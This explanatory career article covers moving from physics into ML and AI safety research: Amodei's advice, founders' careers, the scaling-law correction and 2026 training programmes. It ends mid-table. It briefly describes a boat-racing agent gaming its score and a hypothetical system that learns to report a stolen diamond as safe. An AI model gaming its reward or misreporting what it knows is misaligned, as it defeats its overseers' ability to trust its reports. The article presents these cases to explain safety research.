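# Switching into machine learning and AI safety research from physics and other quantitative fields

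## What the advice says and the reasons given for it

Machine learning (ML) means building systems whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them. Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have moved into both fields. One of them, Dario Amodei, has been telling others since at least 2017 that they can do the same. Amodei trained as a physicist, led the safety team at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gave an early and full version of the advice in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

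Amodei has returned to the subject in several interviews since, and career guides have added details. His 2017 claim was more modest than the impression these sources can give, that a physicist can become a productive ML researcher in a few months. The figures in weeks and months came mostly from other people.

### What the work consists of

Most modern ML systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring its error and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. A researcher changes something about this process, such as the design of the network or the data, runs it again and compares the results. One job posting from Anthropic lists designing and analysing experiments on language models, research on model architecture and data processing, making the training software more efficient,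 and building tools for colleagues. Much of this work is programming. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that implementing models and getting them to work would be more than half the job.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes safety research as a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical safety work means running experiments on trained models. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a program, or agent, playing a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it maximised its score by circling in a lagoon full of targets instead of finishing the race. The score was the wrong objective. Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind then tried replacing the fixed score with human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns from these choices to predict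 what the person would prefer. The agent trains against that prediction, then produces new clips for the person to compare. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about half an hour of these comparisons.

Similarly, a more recent Anthropic posting for safety researchers includes writing scripts and prompts that generate questions to test how models reason in situations that matter for safety. Theoretical safety researchers use mathematics and conceptual argument, often about systems that nobody has built yet. They look for properties that a safe system should have and try to prove theorems about them. 80,000 Hours warns that there are fewer theoretical jobs, especially for people who do not lead research themselves.

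ML groups have historically divided their staff into research scientists, who choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who build and run the software for those experiments. 80,000 Hours draws a similar line between research leads, the vast majority of whom have PhDs, and contributors, who carry out the research and must be very good programmers. In practice the roles overlap. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, an earlier version of the company's careers page, said that large models had removed the boundary and that both groups shared one job title. Anthropic still interviewed engineers and researchers differently, because applicants tended to be strong in either engineering or research. The distinction matters to people considering a switch because the most specific estimates of retraining time are for engineers.

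### The 2017 interview

OpenAI was then a non-profit with about 55 staff. Its technical safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start. Amodei began by limiting his career advice to empirical safety work, the kind he found exciting. People drawn to the formal logic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the same field, would need a different background.

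Wiblin asked whether 25 was too late to move into ML for someone with a degree in, say, economics or logic and no ML background. Amodei replied that he had done no ML himself until he was "28 or 29". He said that skills from related areas transfer fairly easily and that OpenAI already employed people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. But he saw no particular reason for a young student who wants to do ML to do a PhD in another field.

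Amodei advised people who already hold a PhD in another subject against taking a second one. He said that some employers want a doctorate but do not much mind which subject it is in, and that OpenAI hardly cared whether applicants had one. His collaborator Chris Olah had never been to college. Amodei added that people without credentials have to show more technical ability than others.

Instead of a second PhD, Amodei recommended reimplementing papers, which means writing the code for a published method yourself and trying to reproduce its results. He suggested taking a model from a recent paper, getting it to work quickly, then doing another. The exercise teaches a knack that is hard to pick up any other way. Amodei also thought it a good proxy for how someone would do in graduate school and in the test that OpenAI set its applicants. Someone who finds the process painful will probably dislike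 research, and finding it addictive is a reason to go on. It was also cheap, since it required no formal education and a graphics processor cost perhaps a thousand dollars. He admitted that researchers tell one another things that never get into papers, so working at home would only get a person started. The next step he recommended was an internship at a lab or the Brain Residency, a Google programme in which newcomers studied ML alongside the company's researchers.

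The encouragement came with two warnings. OpenAI did not lower its ML bar for people who wanted to work on safety, since plenty of people cared about the subject but very strong ML talent was scarce. Amodei was also suspicious of any safety research that lacked feedback from experiments, because he thought people fool themselves easily. He urged even those doing mathematical or philosophical work on safety to learn as much ML as they could. This advice is awkward for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, because following it takes them away from the part of the field closest to their training. 80,000 Hours is more encouraging and thinks people with a very strong background in mathematics will probably be a good fit for theoretical work.

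### Who put a number on it

The only durations Amodei mentioned were the one year of the Google residency and the year or two that some people spend in a PhD before leaving for a lab. He did not say how many months retraining takes.

The following year, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) gave figures for how much study is needed. Catherine Olsson, who had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain, created the guide for people who wanted to do the same. It allows "a few months" for learning to implement ML algorithms, with at least 200 hours of focused work after learning the basics. These figures are for people with a technical degree who could already pass a software engineering interview at Google.

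The guide's case study is Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong software engineer who knew only basic ML. He asked Amodei what to do and followed the advice, spending about six weeks studying reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) full-time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. Ziegler then interviewed at OpenAI and joined the safety team as an engineer. In its summary of a podcast episode with him, 80,000 Hours compared the six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken, and reported that he believed many others could do the same.

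Ziegler's case is close to a direct test of the 2017 advice, because Amodei both gave the advice and led the team that Ziegler joined. But it is only one case, and someone with a physics PhD may not have the programming ability that Ziegler started with.

Estimates for people from other fields are looser. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that "exceptionally talented people" have moved into safety from other quantitative fields, "sometimes in less than a year", but also says that building up the skills may take several years. It gives a rule of thumb from Google DeepMind's safety team, who would probably want to interview an engineer able to reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. That figure measures how fast a candidate works once trained, not how long the training takes. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a forum post by someone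 with a PhD in combinatorics, describes a slower route. The writer spent a couple of years as a software engineer at startups and then did a fellowship before getting a research post at Timaeus, a small safety organisation.

The lengths of residencies and fellowships are another source of figures. Google's residency lasted a year, and 80,000 Hours gives six months for OpenAI's. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for people moving into safety research, runs for four months according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and a posting from Anthropic lists physics and mathematics among the suitable backgrounds. These programmes have selective entry and experienced supervisors, so their lengths are weak evidence of how long a physicist working alone would need.

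### How the advice changed

By March 2022 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela were running Anthropic, which had about 35 employees. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the host asked why they hired people from outside ML. Daniela Amodei replied that the field was still fairly new, which left room for newcomers, and that Anthropic had done well at helping talented people from related fields transfer their skills. Hiring from outside also enlarged the candidate pool and brought in a wider range of views. Dario Amodei said he was surprised how often such people succeeded, and that they did so less by applying what they already knew than by thinking about problems differently. Anthropic had a residency for them, although it needed engineers most urgently.

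The claim about speed became much stronger in 2023. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked which ways of thinking from physics had carried over so well, and suggested effective theory, which describes a system at one scale while ignoring the finer detail. Amodei instead said that part of it was just that physicists learn things very fast. A new hire with a physics PhD could learn ML and contribute "just very quickly in most cases", he said, because ML did not yet have an enormous amount of depth. He guessed that 30 or 40 physicists worked at Anthropic, partly because several founders were physicists and knew a lot of other physicists to hire.

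In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), when Anthropic had nearly a thousand staff, Amodei repeated that theoretical physicists learn fast and said the company was still hiring them, but he also mentioned the many senior people it had hired, some from competitors. Asked what makes a great researcher, he put open-mindedness first. He thought it often came from being new to a field, and that experience was often a disadvantage. He gave the example of his own early work, when he looked at the same data as everyone else, wondered what would happen if the network were bigger, and plotted the graph.

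His advice to beginners had also changed, and he now told them to start by playing with the models. He remarked that three years earlier people had started by reading the latest reinforcement learning paper, which is roughly what he had told a hypothetical 17-year-old to do in 2017. He still thought the papers were worth reading.

### The argument from young fields

Amodei's most developed reason for hiring physicists is in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Midha pointed out that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds and asked what it was about the training. Laid out in steps, the answer runs as follows:

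1. Some fields rest on a great mass of accumulated knowledge, and becoming an expert takes many years. Biology is the standard example: six months in, hardly anyone can do groundbreaking work.
2. In a field that is very young or moving very fast, long experience is worth less, and it may even get in the way.
3. AI is moving very fast and is still, to some extent, young.
4. So in AI, very talented generalists can often outperform people who have been in the field for a long time.
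5. Physicists are one pool of people with a lot of raw talent and not necessarily any experience of AI.
6. Hiring physicists who have no background in AI is therefore a good bet.

This argument depends very little on physics itself. If it is sound, it applies equally to mathematicians or any other group with as much raw talent, but not to physicists of ordinary ability. Anthropic gives a reason more closely tied to scientific training in another job posting, which describes AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. That reason would favour a good experimental biologist as much as a physicist.

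The second step also combines two conditions, the field's youth and its speed, that affect newcomers differently. A young field has little for a newcomer to learn, but a fast-moving one may have a great deal, and its speed helps newcomers only to the extent that it makes veterans' knowledge obsolete. By 2023 Amodei was already qualifying the claim that the field was young and relying more on its speed. His view had also changed somewhat since 2017, when he told Wiblin that there was "no ceiling" to how much a strong PhD in ML helps. The two positions are compatible if deep knowledge usually helps and occasionally blinds people, but then veterans should keep an advantage in most of the work, and outsiders should do better mainly where somebody needs to ask a new question.

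People who pass the advice on tend to merge three claims. The first is that physicists learn ML fast. Amodei has said so repeatedly from his experience of hiring them, and it is the easiest of the three to believe. The second is that they contribute soon, which depends partly on their surroundings. The people Amodei described to Patel had experienced colleagues and the computers of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models). The third and strongest claim is that they do better than people trained in ML. Amodei said this only of "really talented generalists", who "can often" do so. Testing it would require comparing physicists and ML graduates doing similar work.

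Anthropic may have the data for such a comparison. Amodei told Midha that the company had hired a number of physicists and had statistics on how they had done, and that "it works". Anthropic does not appear to have published those statistics. According to its current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no prior ML experience and about half have PhDs. The page does not break these figures down by subject or include anything on performance. Over 40% of earlier participants in the Fellows Program received full-time offers, but that figure covers all backgrounds. *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("This generation of AI bigwigs all studied physics"; 周, 2026) describes physicists as an important part of Anthropic's talent and reports that the founder of a Chinese internet company has been asking specifically to interview physicists for AI jobs.

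Even if Anthropic published its numbers, they would cover only physicists who had passed its interviews, and there were only a few dozen of them in 2023. A physicist deciding whether to switch would still need to know how many had tried and failed to get that far.

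## How Amodei, Kaplan and other physicists changed fields

### Dario Amodei

Amodei left theoretical physics for biology and reached ML four to six years later. He had started a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton when his father died of a rare illness in 2006. Big Technology, a newsletter that profiled him in 2025, links the death to his decision to work on human biology instead. In 2007 he talked to Michael Berry, a Princeton neuroscientist who studied the retina, and later joined Berry's lab. The lab had no good way to record from many nerve cells at once, so Amodei built an electrode array to do so, which according to 周 led to a paper in 2012. His degree was still in physics, and The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) dates it to 2011.

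He then went to Stanford as a postdoc to study proteins in and around tumours. His supervisor, Parag Mallick, recalled that Amodei knew almost nothing about cancer research and caught up by spending weekends reading everything published on a topic. Amodei came to see the complexity of the biology as "beyond human scale" and began experimenting with ML to cope with it.

Amodei's first ML job was at the Chinese search company Baidu, where Andrew Ng had $100 million to spend on AI. Ng's team was unsure how to assess an applicant whose background looked like biology. Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014 and worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. The team's 2015 paper showed that performance improved with model size, and Amodei said the smoothness of the trends had a big impact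 on him. He left within a year for Google Brain, where he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and moved to OpenAI in 2016.

Amodei told Wiblin that he did no ML until he was "28 or 29". He was born in 1983 and was already 24 in the spring of 2007, so he was 31 when he joined Baidu. If he remembered his age correctly, he started ML between 2011 and early 2013, around the beginning of his time at Stanford. 周 dates his interest in deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks) to 2012 or 2013, which roughly agrees. He had therefore been acquainted with ML for two to four years before his first job in it.

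### Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish

Kaplan came to AI directly from physics and kept his physics post. After a Harvard doctorate and a postdoc at Stanford and its particle accelerator laboratory, he became a professor at Johns Hopkins University in 2012, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, Ph.D*. He worked on particle physics, cosmology and quantum gravity. In a talk to students and founders, Y Combinator's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), he said he had become frustrated and a little bored because progress was too slow. When friends told him that AI was becoming a big deal, he did not believe them, because people had been working on it for 50 years and the methods he knew from his student days had not excited him.

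Amodei was one of those friends. Chris Olah, another future co-founder, met Amodei and Kaplan while the two were postdocs. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei recalled that he kept showing Kaplan results, without ever explicitly pitching AI to him, until Kaplan agreed that the models were very general.

By May 2016 Kaplan was interested enough to advise Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, on attracting physicists to AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), he thought that established physicists would probably not want to switch, and that those who leave physics often find jobs through their peers. Kaplan was an established physicist himself, but he soon switched, and he found work through his peers.

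周 reports that Kaplan began spending part of his time on ML in early 2018, more than five years into his professorship. Lessie, a site of machine-generated career profiles, lists him as a research consultant at OpenAI from January 2019, which fits his statement in June 2025 that he had worked on AI for about six years. Also in 2019, he wrote *Notes on Contemporary Machine Learning for Physicists*, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) still included on a physics reading list. His paper on scaling laws followed in January 2020. These laws are empirical formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* still describes him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins, where he has taught deep learning.

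McCandlish, who led that paper with Kaplan, wrote his doctoral thesis on quantum gravity at Stanford. He worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. In his first year there, he was lead author of a study with Kaplan and Amodei on how many training examples a network should process before each update to its weights.

| | Left physics | First ML study | First ML post | First major result |
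|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2007, for neuroscience | 2011 to early 2013 | November 2014, Baidu | 2015, Deep Speech 2 |
| Kaplan | Still holds his professorship | Early 2018, part-time | January 2019, OpenAI | January 2020, scaling laws |
| McCandlish | By 2018 | 2018 or earlier | 2018, OpenAI | January 2020, scaling laws |

Kaplan took about a year to go from first studying machine learning to his first position in it, and Amodei took two to four years. Neither man retrained in a few months, but both were doing other research at the time, and Kaplan's part-time year might amount to a few months of full-time study. More encouragingly, each contributed to an important result within about a year of joining a well-equipped team.

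### Physicists outside the founding group

Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI in 2024, took much longer. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he said that he took an AI class as an undergraduate and dismissed the subject. He discovered ML in 2010 or 2011, near the start of graduate school. He earned a physics PhD at MIT, did a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and co-wrote the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. By the time he joined OpenAI, he had known about ML for about 13 years and had been publishing on it for several.

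周 describes two faster moves. Yao Shunyu, who has a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics, spent only two weeks in a Berkeley postdoc in 2024 before leaving to work on Claude at Anthropic. His is the quickest switch among these careers, though 周 does not say how much ML he already knew. Jiang Xu, who also has a physics PhD, became interested in 2016 when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion. He taught himself Python and ML, took Ng's free online course and contributed to open-source projects. That got him his first AI job, in Silicon Valley, and a year later he joined OpenAI. Jiang's route is the closest to what Amodei recommended in 2017.

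### What physics contributed to the scaling laws

Kaplan told the Y Combinator audience that he used to hear brilliant AI researchers say that learning converges exponentially, and he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. He called this a dumb question, but the answer has large practical consequences. If error fell exponentially with a model's size, each fixed addition to the size would cut the error by the same fraction. Under a power law, the size has to be multiplied by a fixed factor each time to get the same cut. Each improvement then requires a larger increase in size than the last, but the improvement remains predictable over a huge range.

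To find out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models learned to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in text from the web. The researchers measured the loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For models with plenty of data, trained until they stopped improving, they found

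L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. The exponent, 0.076, is small. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a reduction of 5%. A model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower, and halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times larger. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a fall from 2.83 to 2.38. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model assigned to the correct token rises from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 11.

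The loss also followed power laws in the amount of data and computation, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The network's shape had only a slight effect on the loss, even when Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

The physics training shows most clearly in how Kaplan and colleagues combined model size and data in one equation for the loss. Before fitting anything, they listed conditions the equation should satisfy, as theoretical physicists often do to narrow down an unknown equation. A change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss. With unlimited data the equation should reduce to the law for size alone, and with unlimited size to the law for data alone. They also wanted the loss to have an expansion in whole powers of 1/D, where D is the number of tokens, though they admitted the theoretical support for this was weaker. They compared the result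 to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

Kaplan told Y Combinator that he used little of his specialist knowledge in AI. The work did not consist of applying quantum field theory, although approximations for very large matrices, familiar in physics and mathematics, have been somewhat useful. It helped more to look for the biggest trends and make them as precise as possible. Roberts argues more broadly that the mathematics of deep learning and its quick alternation between theory and experiment both suit physicists. When Sequoia's interviewer asked him whether so many physicists had moved into AI by coincidence, through herd behaviour or because they were well suited to it, he said yes to all three.

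But physicists did not discover the power laws on their own. Joel Hestness, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu had published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues called that line of work perhaps the closest to their own. They also cited studies from 2001 that used a power law to relate performance to the amount of data.

The 2020 paper, which had ten authors, also depended on experienced ML people. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei, who had by then worked at three AI labs, gave guidance. Alec Radford, the lead author of the first two GPT papers, worked on the model code and the text datasets. Tom Brown, who had been at Google Brain, helped build the efficient model code with Rewon Child and Scott Gray. Without such colleagues, two physicists with the same question would have had to build the code and datasets first.

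### The correction

The most influential practical advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was partly wrong. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. By their result, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

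Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In their most direct test, they trained models of various sizes on each of nine fixed computing budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each. The best size grew as the budget to the power 0.49. A second method gave an exponent of 0.50, and a third, which fitted an equation to all the losses, gave 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted that equation and got 0.51. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the computation calls for a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text.

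To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the first estimate was so far off because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Researchers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. Two papers from 2024 tested that explanation, and both found that it accounted for little of the gap.

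Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the part of the network that turns tokens into lists of numbers. This makes almost no difference in a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters the embeddings can be half the total, and many of the 2020 models were small. When Pearce and Song restricted Hoffmann's equation to the 2020 range of sizes and left out the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

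In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) approximately reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' original experiment, then changed one thing at a time. They started from its raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had reduced to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. The results below are from one of their two datasets.

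| Stage | Exponent | Best growth in model size for ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the training settings to each model's size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

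The two papers weigh the causes of the error differently, but both find that the counting method mattered and that small models made the problem worse. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embeddings from their count because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Their preference for a clean trend helped them find the law, but it also contributed to the error. The rest of the error came from training details that experienced ML researchers know to worry about. Several of the co-authors had that experience, so being new to the field does not fully explain the mistake.

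Later work has partly vindicated the form of Kaplan's 2020 equation. Hoffmann's equation is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the loss that no model can remove and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Model size (N) and data (D) contribute separately, whereas in Kaplan's equation they interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, restored the interaction by raising the sum of the last two terms to a fitted power. For runs far larger than those used in the fit, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own set of models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another. Developers also deliberately depart from Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

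### What the careers have in common

Most of these physicists had friends or contacts in the field. Kaplan knew Dario Amodei, and one of the founders recalled in *Building Anthropic* that he had helped to recruit McCandlish. Anthropic later hired from the same network. According to 周, Daniela Amodei said that about two-thirds of the company's first 15 or so employees had physics PhDs, and that it had an internal "Physicist Pipeline" for training such people in ML. Ng approached Dario Amodei, but it was Amodei's code that persuaded the team at Baidu. Jiang, too, seems to have relied on work he could show.

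They also took limited personal risks. Amodei, McCandlish, Roberts, Yao and Jiang had all finished their doctorates, and Kaplan kept a professorship he could return to. As far as the published accounts show, none of them had to live on savings while learning ML, although Jiang's finances during his self-study are unclear.

Finally, the founders did their best-known work with a company's computers. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training the largest model in the 2020 paper for the standard number of steps took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. A graphics processor performing ten trillion operations a second would need almost four years for that one run. Useful research on scaling does not always require so much computing power. Kaplan told the Y Combinator audience about Andy Jones, who worked alone with perhaps a single graphics processor and found similar regularities in programs that learn the board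 game Hex. Jones chose Hex because it is simpler than Go, which he did not have the computing power to study. Pearce and Song checked their explanation of the 2020 error by training five models, the largest of which had 4.6 million parameters.

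## How to make the switch in 2026

Someone leaving physics or mathematics in late 2026 can still begin as Kaplan did, part-time and on an academic salary. The steps below are ordered from least to most commitment, so that people who dislike the work can stop before they have given up much.

### Taking stock

Most people with a quantitative degree already know enough mathematics. ARENA, a bootcamp in London that teaches ML for safety work, asks applicants to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. 80,000 Hours considers mathematics much less important than programming and practical ML. Physicists tend to be good at estimating how large an effect should be before they measure it. Mathematicians can prove things, but some have never fitted a model to data. Statisticians know how to design an experiment and how far to trust a noisy result, which is valuable in testing AI models. Economists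 are practised at separating causes from correlations, though they may need more linear algebra.

All four usually lack software practice, such as using version control, writing tests and producing code that a colleague can run. They have rarely debugged a training run, which is hard because a network with a bug in its code often still trains but performs somewhat worse. They also don't know the literature, including which famous results later work has corrected.

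ARENA's surveys give a rough idea of the gap. Twelve of the 26 people who finished its course in June 2026 held or were studying for doctorates, and the group's fields included particle physics, epidemiology and neuroscience. At the start, they rated themselves on average 4.3 out of 10 for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and 2.9 for building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. By the end, those averages had risen to 7.0 and 7.6. The previous group, in January, had more software engineers and started at 4.9 and 5.5. These are self-ratings, and ARENA suspects that academics from outside the field were especially conscious of what they didn't know.

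AI coding agents write routine research code quickly, so there is less need to memorise a library's commands. A newcomer still has to decide what to run, read what the agent wrote and judge whether the result is believable. Some programmes now want people who are keen to work this way. For example, LASR Labs, which runs 13-week team projects in London, looks for an interest in "augmented/automated research skills". But newcomers still have to be able to program without help, because many programmes set coding tests.

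### Testing fit

Amodei's 2017 test was to reimplement papers in TensorFlow, Google's ML library, often for game-playing agents, on a $1,000 graphics card. PyTorch has since displaced TensorFlow in most research. Small language models have largely replaced the games, though reinforcement learning is still worth knowing because developers use it to train language models. Beginners can now rent a graphics processor by the hour instead of buying a card. According to Anthropic, participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, so a beginner can practise with much the same tools.

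ARENA's public course materials include a good candidate for a first reimplementation. The aim is to find out how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicts "Mary" as the next word after text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The experimenter runs the model on this text and records the output of each internal component. They then run it on a version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". In this second run, they replace one component's output with the recorded one and see whether the prediction shifts back towards "Mary". Repeating the swap for every component shows which ones carry information about the right name.

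An agent can now write the code for an experiment like this in far less than the few hundred hours Google DeepMind's safety team once allowed for a typical paper. Finishing a reimplementation therefore shows much less about a person's ability than it used to. It still shows something if the person writes the central calculation unaided, records a prediction before every run, and then changes a setting that the original researchers left alone. Asking an agent to hide a mistake in the code and then looking for it is good debugging practice.

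The checking matters because code can run and produce a clean trend but still lead to a wrong conclusion, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues about model size. An agent told to reproduce their 2020 paper could easily have repeated the mistake. The test can still measure whether someone notices such problems and enjoys tracking them down. Amodei's question of whether the work feels painful or addictive now applies mostly to the checking.

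Studying with other people helps. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time course based on ARENA's curriculum. On average, participants put their chances of finishing the material alone at 42%. They met on Saturdays and studied for about three and a half hours during the rest of the week.

### Choosing a kind of research

Empirical safety work has more jobs and gives quicker feedback, so it is the natural choice for most physicists, statisticians and economists. Mathematicians have more reason to hesitate, because much of this work makes little use of their main strength. The selection process at MATS, a non-profit that places newcomers with established safety researchers, is an example. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to come from MATS, gives the formula used to score empirical applicants for summer 2026. Mathematics counted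 for 7% of the total score, a fifth of the 35% given to technical skills, while ML engineering counted for 17.5%.

The weights varied by subject, however. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, mathematics and research skills mattered a great deal to mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Mentors working on how to control and oversee AI systems cared more about software engineering. Interpretability is therefore a sensible compromise for a mathematician willing to run experiments.

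For the theoretical route, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and about as long trying to come up with new ideas. One of its suggested topics is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if its training rewarded answers that looked right to people watching the screen, it may have learned to report that the diamond is safe. The exercise is to propose a training method that would prevent this, then look for cases where it fails.

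The Alignment Research Center, which works on this problem, was open in 2023 to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creative people who had proved theorems or designed algorithms, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, and had thought a lot about AI alignment. But few organisations hire for this work, and most roles that support it are probably in universities. Feedback is also scarce, so a mentor matters more than in empirical work. A mathematician who is unsure could spend 40 hours on the diamond problem and 40 on a reimplementation, then compare the results and how much they wanted to continue with each.

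People making the switch also have to choose between research and engineering. A PhD in any subject gives practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda, which research roles need. Engineering roles require stronger software skills. 80,000 Hours quotes a hiring manager at Anthropic who would immediately want to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, fix a very serious bug in a major ML library or add a complex feature to one. Few theoretical physicists could do that unaided. Since AI agents have taken over more of the coding than of the judgement about what to test, research looks like the better choice for most people who already have a doctorate.

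### Producing one public result

The first project should be small enough to finish in about three months of evenings. Reimplementing a paper and investigating one question it left open is enough. The project need not be expensive; Pearce and Song, for example, used tiny models. For anything likely to take over 100 hours, 80,000 Hours advises asking for feedback on the choice of paper before starting, perhaps from a lab the person would like to join.

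Newcomers should post the result and its code online, even if the experiment failed. MATS recommends LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites, for sharing ideas and getting feedback. It also makes sense to write to the researchers whose work the project builds on, with a specific question they can answer quickly.

A project in the field can make a large difference to an application. Research skills made up half of the score for empirical applicants to MATS in summer 2026, and *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a multiplier that adjusted them for relevance. Experience directly related to the proposed research counted in full, adjacent experience counted for 85% and distant experience for 60%. A physicist with 90 out of 100 for research skills would drop to 76.5 if their experience counted as adjacent, and to 54 if it counted as distant, behind someone with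 60 and directly relevant experience. One finished safety project may be enough to move a physicist up a category.

A researcher who has commented on two of an applicant's drafts can also write a reference. In *MATS fellow selection*, references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than other references. Publication record was the most consistent signal across the years.

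### Applying

Of the main routes, ARENA teaches, while MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program pay people to do research under a mentor. Two smaller organisations, Iliad and PIBBSS, aim more directly at academics. Iliad (2026) offers an 11-week fellowship in applied mathematics for AI alignment, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It wants the sort of people who would do a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but doesn't require the degree. Iliad also runs a short taught course, and its *Announcing* (2026) offered $5,000 towards travel and housing for the three-week version in August. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, is running its first winter fellowship in Cape Town, which pays $3,000 a month according to the listings site Opportunity Desk (2026).

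| Programme | Length | Pay | Entry requirements | Admission rate | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | Reasoning and research potential; no ML experience needed | 4–7% | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security |
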